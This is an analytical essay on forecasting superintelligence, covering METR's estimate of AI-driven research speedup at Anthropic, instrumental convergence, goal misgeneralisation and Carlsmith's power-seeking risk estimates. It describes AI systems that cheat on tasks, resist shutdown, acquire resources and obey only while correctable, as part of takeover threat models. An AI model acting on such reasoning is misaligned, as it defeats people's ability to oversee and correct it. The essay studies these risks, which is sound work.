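Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers just over three years and Lifland's covers 43. The two forecasters use the same model and most of the same evidence, and they nearly agree on the earliest plausible date. They disagree mainly about how likely it is that something will hold AI back for a long time.

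### When AI speeds up AI research

A simple extrapolation assumes the pace of progress doesn't depend on how good AI already is. That assumption fails once AI does much of the research that improves AI, because each improvement then helps produce the next. This is the feedback behind I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". It does not guarantee an explosion, because useful ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

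Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so doubling software quality doubles the research workforce. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is explosive.

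If the first doubling of quality takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Months taken by each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, … | About 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192, … | About 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 2, even infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months, so growth would continue until it reached some limit that the model leaves out. With r at 0.5, AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly. So someone can accept that AI speeds up AI research and still deny that this will lead to an explosion.

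The condition is stricter if researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that research input is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises research input by only 41%. For growth to be explosive, each doubling of research input would have to more than quadruple software quality. Developers also need time to train new models before they can benefit from better methods. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

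Developers have achieved some of their recent gains by having models do more computation on each task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the first AI systems to match human researchers work this way, they may cost more to run than the people they could replace. The developer could then afford relatively few copies, so reaching human level would not suddenly give it millions of extra researchers. This is a good reason to expect a slower start, but it weakens as running costs fall, and a company might pay far more than a human salary for research that put it ahead of its rivals.

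### The November 2026 update

In November 2026 forecasters got an outside estimate of how strong this feedback had become at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

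The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

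Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches 80% of the measured increase, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In the project's previous update, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

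The update concentrates on a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone, even if it could instead have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors tried several ways of dating it:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs |
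| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much research speedup each point on the capabilities index brings | December 2027, or July 2027 if meaningful automation began only in the past year |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone cause explosive growth | Some time in 2027 |
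| Keep only those runs of the project's own model that reach a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

When the authors also required the model to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, its dates moved later.

After weighing these results, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which falls somewhat short of superintelligence.

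Most of the methods give a date in 2027 or 2028, but several extend the same few months of data from one company, so those could all be wrong for the same reason. The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the model runs that matched an event to which the model had given less than a 4% chance. When such an unlikely event happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the runs that match the event still contain whatever assumptions made it seem unlikely. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion.

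### How much the evidence supports

Readers cannot check METR's main conclusion. The terms of the visit let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence, but it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

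METR had some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the METR team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

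The estimate is also lower when it includes other developers' models. METR found that progress across all developers had sped up by a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If AI also caused 80% of this smaller acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, which would have surprised forecasters much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

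Another doubt is whether AI could have sped up researchers enough to double the overall pace. Models improve through better software and more training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that software progress would then have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, assuming software used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress.

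Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiments stay on their old trend, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra assumes software progress becomes 2 to 3 times faster, which requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside, because ideas have become harder to find during months of faster work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speedup at about 5, and the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8.

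Anthropic staff reported a roughly 12-fold speedup in October, which seems to fit, but the number comes from informal polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR gave the polls little weight. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that even a sevenfold speedup is implausible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The 98% figure follows if research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, since matching a sevenfold speedup would then take 49 times as many people.

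OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, and the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the full effect of AI must be larger. The survey also covered researchers at OpenAI, not Anthropic. It casts more doubt on the speedups Anthropic's employees reported than on METR's measurement of Anthropic's models.

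Tadepalli suggests that the measurement may also reflect faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its old trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI gave researchers no extra help. If much of the acceleration came from chips, extending it into 2027 means assuming that Anthropic can keep getting more of them.

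These objections make the 2027 dates less certain, but they do not justify returning to the August forecasts, which gave little weight to an acceleration that METR later measured. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates substantially.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive must also estimate how long AI will take to go from automating AI research to exceeding human experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that many people with late timelines expect this step to be slow, because AI may need data from fields where experiments are slow or success is hard to judge. METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks, so its findings give these sceptics little reason to change their estimates of how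 long the step will take.

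## Inferring consequences from a system's goals and abilities

Trends in task lengths or company revenue can suggest when AI will become very capable, but not what it will do. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so forecasters have no past behavior to extrapolate from. Many of them reason instead from the system's goals and its ability to achieve them.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

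Yudkowsky set out this way of reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. When he tried to guess the next move of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, he could only name the move that looked best to him. He would have guessed the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position, even though he expected Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. His other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

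On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from chess programs to AI that acts in the real world. They claim that as such systems get smarter, their actions become harder to predict and their success becomes easier to predict. The argument has four premises:

1. The system is steering towards a goal, and we know roughly which outcomes would satisfy it.
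2. The system has at least one way to bring about such an outcome.
3. The system is much better at finding ways to succeed than its opponents are at finding ways to stop it.
4. Its opponents cannot change the game, for example by switching the system off.

If all four hold, the system will probably achieve its goal, even though nobody can say in advance how.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the term, named after Vernor Vinge, for being less confident about a very intelligent system's exact actions and more confident about their final result. The entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both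 programs, but you should expect RandomBlue to play much worse.

A surprising move also implies different things depending on which system made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So believing that a system is skilled adds information to a forecast that isn't in any list of probabilities for its next move.

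### What the inference needs

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport knows that the friend wants to get them to their flight, but also has to trust that the friend can plan a route and knows the city.

Superior skill helps only when a task leaves room for improvement. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will draw, even if one is much cleverer than the other. Arbital makes a similar exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play.

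The premise that opponents cannot change the game is the hardest one to apply outside chess. Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat a human who keeps to the rules, but it can't stop one from unplugging the computer. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the available actions. People could withhold chips, electricity or permission, or refuse to build the system at all. A superintelligence might also have options that people haven't imagined. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. The chess comparison can't show whether people or the AI would be better at changing the game, because that depends on their relative power.

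### Common means to unknown goals

The chess argument also depends on knowing the goal, but nobody knows what goal a superintelligence would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the same means are useful for many different goals, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of Bostrom's work, lists five of these means: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to prove theorems could both benefit from more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

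Arbital compares reasoning about a superintelligence to examining a giant alien machine. If the machine contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a forecaster can be more confident about the means a superintelligence will use than about its final goals.

The argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe combines this idea with three others:

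1. Some means, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, serve most of the goals that a superintelligence might have.
2. A superintelligence will recognise those means and use them.
3. Its goals will differ from human goals so much that it will not protect people who are in its way.
4. People will be unable to stop it.

Together these imply that people would probably lose control of the resources they depend on, whatever the system's final goal. Instrumental convergence alone does not imply this, because a superintelligence could gather resources to cure diseases and give them up when people asked.

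Yampolskiy writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will arrive at the same instrumental goals. Bostrom makes the more defensible claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI whose only goal is to win tonight's chess game, and which is almost certain to win, gains very little from a second data centre. And if people would switch off any AI that resisted them, an AI could serve almost any goal better by obeying. Its obedience while people can still switch it off is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

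### Whether trained goals will match human ones

Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing a goal into it directly. Many different goals could produce the same scores. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. Its developers may think it has learned to solve mazes when it has learned to prefer red floors. Nobody would notice the difference until the robot left the maze, found red paint and began painting the ground.

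Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this premise. Models have sometimes learned to score well without doing what their developers intended. For example, agents METR tested cheated on long tasks. This makes it hard to believe that training reliably produces exactly the goals developers want.

Some evidence also points the other way. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord recalls an older fear that an AI would become extremely powerful before anyone could teach it what people care about. Language models have instead learned a good deal about human values before becoming powerful, from millions of pages of writing in which people judge one another's conduct. A model can know what people value without pursuing it, but developers no longer have to explain human values from scratch.

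There is fairly strong evidence that trained goals will differ somewhat from the intended ones, but much weaker evidence that they will differ enough for a superintelligence to disregard human survival. All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still correct. One of the main things forecasters disagree about is how far it applies to systems that people can't correct.

### How much "it gets what it wants" predicts

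Suppose you are about to play a chess engine as strong as Stockfish, but its programmer tossed a coin to decide whether it would play to win or to lose. Its skill makes the result almost certain once you know how the coin landed. Until then, you should give the engine about a 50% chance of winning, the same as in a game between equals. You can predict that the engine will achieve its goal, but not whether that means winning or losing.

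Even without knowing which result the engine is aiming for, you could predict that a draw is less likely than in a game between equals, because the engine will steer hard towards either a win or a loss. Both versions of the engine also need the computer to stay on. Greater ability therefore makes moderate outcomes less likely and steps that serve either goal more likely, but the final result remains as uncertain as the goal.

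Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is no easy way to know a system's goal in advance. If "goal" means the outcomes that a system tends to bring about, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know its goal. If the goal is something the system learned in training, we first have to find out which goal it learned. We could start from a known goal only if engineers could build it in directly, which today's methods don't allow. Their argument is strong against anyone who assumes a particular goal, but less damaging to instrumental convergence, which assumes only that the system has some large, long-term goal.

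In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested a way to narrow the possibilities. Forecasters could list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, then work out which world would best satisfy each set of values. The future would probably settle into one of those worlds. This would give a manageable number of forecasts, but the method works only if developers can give a superintelligence the values they choose. If training can produce unintended goals, the list must also include goals that no person holds.

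### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy's proof, that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, concerns exact choices. To see what it leaves open, write the chance of an outcome as a sum over all the plans the system might choose:

P(outcome) = sum of P(plan) × P(outcome if the system follows that plan)

Suppose an engine has 1,000 equally likely plans and each leads to a win 99% of the time. Your best guess at its plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but you can still forecast a win with 99% confidence. The proof shows a limit on how well anyone can estimate the chance of each plan, but that limit hardly matters when nearly all the plans lead to the same result.

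Not knowing which plan a system will choose matters much more when the plans lead to different results. Someone who is sure that Stockfish will win can't say whether it will still have its queen at the end, because some winning plans sacrifice the queen and others keep it. If a superintelligence's goal has nothing to do with people, human survival could likewise depend on which plan it chooses. Yampolskiy says that most paths to a desirable state of the world are unsafe, usually because of their side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect almost every plan to end in human extinction, so they don't need to know which one the system would choose. But their conclusion depends on the premises about convergent means and mismatched goals, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't supply either premise.

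Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof alone. People can sometimes show that every choice available to a system is harmless without knowing which one it will make, as with a chess program that can output only legal moves. Such a guarantee is harder to find for a system with wide access to the world.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a related result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who showed that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators. The result therefore does not rule out methods that work on particular designs.

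They try to close that gap with their own argument, which starts from the premise that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and know the answer in advance, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist. But the premise is only about certainty, so the argument does little to rule out probable forecasts. For example, a strong chess engine facing a beginner could forecast its own victory with great confidence before it considered a single move.

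### Limits that self-improvement cannot remove

Benthall attacks a different part of the case, the assumption that an AI could quickly make itself far more capable. Bostrom models growth in intelligence as

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose effort always equals the system's intelligence, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 148 after five years. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, intelligence gains one point a year and reaches only 6.

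Benthall then looks at prediction, which almost any goal requires, and represents it with Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the data D, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards. A system could become better at prediction in four ways, and Benthall argues that changing its own software would not take it far in any of them:

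| What the system could improve | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It cannot do better than a perfect calculation |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware sets a maximum |
| The prior | The system has no intelligent way to improve it without data |
| The data | No fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world to get more |

A system trying to predict better would therefore mainly need faster hardware and more informative data, and both may become harder to get as the system improves. Benthall accepts that this argument against an intelligence explosion is not decisive.

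One reply is that a ceiling matters only if it is low, and Benthall doesn't show that people or present AI systems are anywhere near the limits of accuracy or speed. AI companies also keep adding chips and data, so a system inside one would not have to rely on software alone. The limit on the prior is also weaker than it looks, because an AI that designs its successor can use everything it has learned to choose how the successor will learn. Even in the slow version of the growth model, intelligence keeps rising and can eventually pass the human level. The objection mostly concerns how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Benthall accepts, for the sake of argument, that a sufficiently intelligent system would determine the fate of the world.

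Other limits come from the world itself. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, historical averages predict the weather better than detailed simulations do. In a pinball example from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, since 5¹² is about 240 million. Someone who knew the ball's position only to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces, so measuring ten million times more precisely would gain only ten more. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the general objection that beyond some point the environment is too unpredictable for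 more intelligence to help much.

Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post replied that intelligent agents both predict and steer. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and people prepare for many kinds of weather instead of forecasting each storm months ahead. Steering also has limits, since, as one commenter noted, an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if human behaviour is partly chaotic, a superintelligence might find it hard to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. But people manipulate one another without such precision, and an AI competing with humans only needs to cope with uncertainty better than they do. Chaos is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI could make detailed long-range plans than to doubt that it could win.

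### Experience that a data centre cannot supply

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord objects that intelligence is different from capability. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might resemble an exceptionally bright new graduate. It could be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism, finance or politics and still lack the experience for a senior one. To run Apple, it would need to understand the company's culture, earn people's trust and perhaps live through a business cycle. Ord guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

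Ord's brilliant graduate is not yet a superintelligence, because experienced people would still do senior jobs better than it would. A forecast of arrival should therefore include some of the delay, and a forecast of consequences should include the rest, such as the time companies need to adopt the system.

Ord was reworking an argument from Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs the written record contains descriptions of the work but few records of someone doing it. Training on such material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI that learned more from each example would still need examples. Simulation may not help either, because some relevant facts, such as which product customers will prefer, don't exist until people choose. An isolated AI would also struggle to tell whether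 it was improving. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability.

Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, replied that AI might come to learn much faster. A toddler can recognise pigs in very different pictures after seeing one example, so far more efficient learning is possible. Ord added that thousands of copies of an AI could pool what they learn. But the two agreed that 10,000 copies working in law firms for a year, though they could learn a lot about rare kinds of client, would learn nothing about an event that happens once in 30 years, because they would have seen only that one year. Wiblin also suggested that companies could record experts at work. Ord thought this was possible but warned that employees may refuse, as he says happened at Meta.

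Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a fuller reply. It accepts that present methods would need enormous amounts of data to automate every job, but argues that AI systems doing research in a data centre might first invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then collect the necessary data in a few months. A program trained to play chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Likewise, a learning algorithm that AI discovers on virtual tasks might work on real ones.

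Forethought still expects shortages of data to slow progress. AI would have to create training material better than anything humans have produced, and learn to use new techniques that no textbook covers. These problems would make each step take longer, perhaps by half, but each could still be shorter than the one before. In the earlier example, ten doublings of software quality took 40 months. A 50% delay at every step would stretch that to 60 months, and growth would still be explosive.

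Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' scenario, in which AI becomes able to transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. This requires research inside a data centre to produce a learning method that works well on unfamiliar jobs. Reed doubts that the AI could recognise such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought replies that AI companies would have access to some real tasks. Neither side can yet point to a system that has made this transition, so forecasters can be more confident that the need for experience will cause some delay than about its length.

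### From more to less foreseeable

Some features of a world with superintelligence are easier to foresee because they don't depend on the system's goal. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Bostrom adds that if several independent systems competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. The table below starts with the features that require the fewest assumptions.

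| Aspect of superintelligence | How foreseeable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It will not break the laws of physics | Very | The laws apply at every level of intelligence, though people may not know all of them |
| It will beat humans in contests with a clear goal and fixed rules | Very | The goal is known and opponents cannot change the game, provided the contest leaves room for greater skill |
| It will seek resources and try to stay in operation | Fairly, if it has a large, long-term goal | Many goals call for these means, but limited goals may not, and resisting people may cost more than it gains |
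| Competing systems will respond to costs and benefits | Fairly, if there are several of them | Economic reasoning applies to many different goals, but one system might dominate |
| Its economic effects will lag behind its intelligence | Direction fairly, length poorly | Some skills need real-world experience, but nobody knows how efficiently future AI will learn |
| Whether humanity will survive | Disputed | The answer depends on the system's goals, its power relative to people and the side effects of its plans |
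| Its final goal | Poorly | Many goals fit the same behaviour in training |
| The exact actions it will take | Hardly at all | Predicting all of them would require equal intelligence |
| The detailed long-term effects of those actions on chaotic systems | Hardly at all, even for the superintelligence | Small uncertainties grow until they swamp the forecast |

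## Estimating consequences step by step and by survey

Reasoning from goals and abilities can show how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, but not how likely it is to do so. Forecasters mainly estimate that probability either by splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each, or by asking a panel of people for the overall probability directly. Both methods have produced estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100.

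### Carlsmith's six premises

If an outcome requires several things to happen, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Every factor after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so a forecaster estimating the third has to imagine a world in which the first two have already happened.

The best-known estimate of this kind is from Carlsmith (2021), who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it doesn't have to kill anyone. The argument concerns "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make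 and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
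| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most such behaviour |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
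| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The result depends heavily on premises 3 and 5. Raising both from 40% to 80% increases it from 5.1% to 20.6%, and lowering both to 20% reduces it to 1.3%. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

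The date matters less in this calculation. If someone is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070, the 65% becomes 100%, but the total rises only to 7.9%. An early arrival might also make premise 3 more likely, because researchers would have less time to solve the problem. Even so, most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the systems will do and how people will respond.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

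By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He had given APS systems a 65% chance of existing, so his original estimate implied about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe if they did exist (5% divided by 65%). This meant that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that they would not cause one. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that.

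A general test of a forecaster's consistency is whether their present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If that average is higher, they should raise their estimate now. They should therefore see at most a 1/x chance of their estimate growing x-fold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% today can't consistently think there is a 30% chance that they will put it at 10% in five years, since that possibility alone adds 3% to the average.

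The test assumes that the later judgment will be better. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith considered this objection and decided to trust his future self, who would have seen the systems.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier two.

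### Does a longer chain lower the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argued that Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version of his argument, giving the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, or about 5% overall. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or about 77% overall.

They disagreed mainly about AI itself, but Soares also blamed the method. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. With n steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares found a smaller effect in his own answers. His quick estimates for all six premises multiplied to 69%, 8 points less than his answer for three.

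An estimate from a long chain of steps can also be wrong if the steps share a cause that the forecaster overlooks. Suppose two steps both depend on how competently governments respond to AI. If governments are competent, each step has a 10% chance, and if they are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. The two cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying gives 25%. The correct chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41%. Once the first step has happened, governments are probably incompetent, so the second has an 82% chance.

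Soares thinks something similar applies to premises 4 and 5. He expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so if premise 4 is true, premise 5 probably is too. He also doubts that people would learn from a smaller disaster. He predicted that governments would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 did trillions of dollars of damage. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5. But he pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after far smaller accidents, and thought that an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and intense international cooperation.

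Disaster could also happen in ways that the chain leaves out. If there are three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 14%. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six premises. He left out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He does not think the missing routes account for most of the risk from power-seeking AI, because nearly every scenario involves capable systems, a hard technical problem and a failure to stop those systems.

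Soares's last point is that the forecaster chooses which outcome depends on every step in the chain. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contains a related complaint, that Carlsmith should ask how people could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one.

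Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts, and that it is fine to multiply the probabilities of, for example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. But survival doesn't strictly require all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. Carlsmith also thought an argument with three premises was too short to be fairly accused of padding. His three-premise version gives almost the same total as the original, but he deliberately kept the two consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that length had no effect.

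The dispute gives forecasters good reason to estimate the outcome directly as well as by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. It also gives them good reason to estimate the chance of survival through its own series of steps, and to look for causes that connect the steps. If the resulting estimates are inconsistent, at least one of them doesn't match what the forecaster believes.

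Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, makes the opposite objection, that a few high values can dominate the average if people are uncertain about each step by several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% and says the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But acting on a low typical value can be a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% faces an overall risk of 5.9%, even though the risk is probably 1%.

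### Superforecasters answer the same questions

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. Twenty-one first answered alone in September 2022. They could then question one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and they gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

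| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
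| Overall answer | About 5% | Above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive and would be hard to make safe, but much lower probabilities for what would happen next. Their answers imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 but only a 0.5% chance of human disempowerment.

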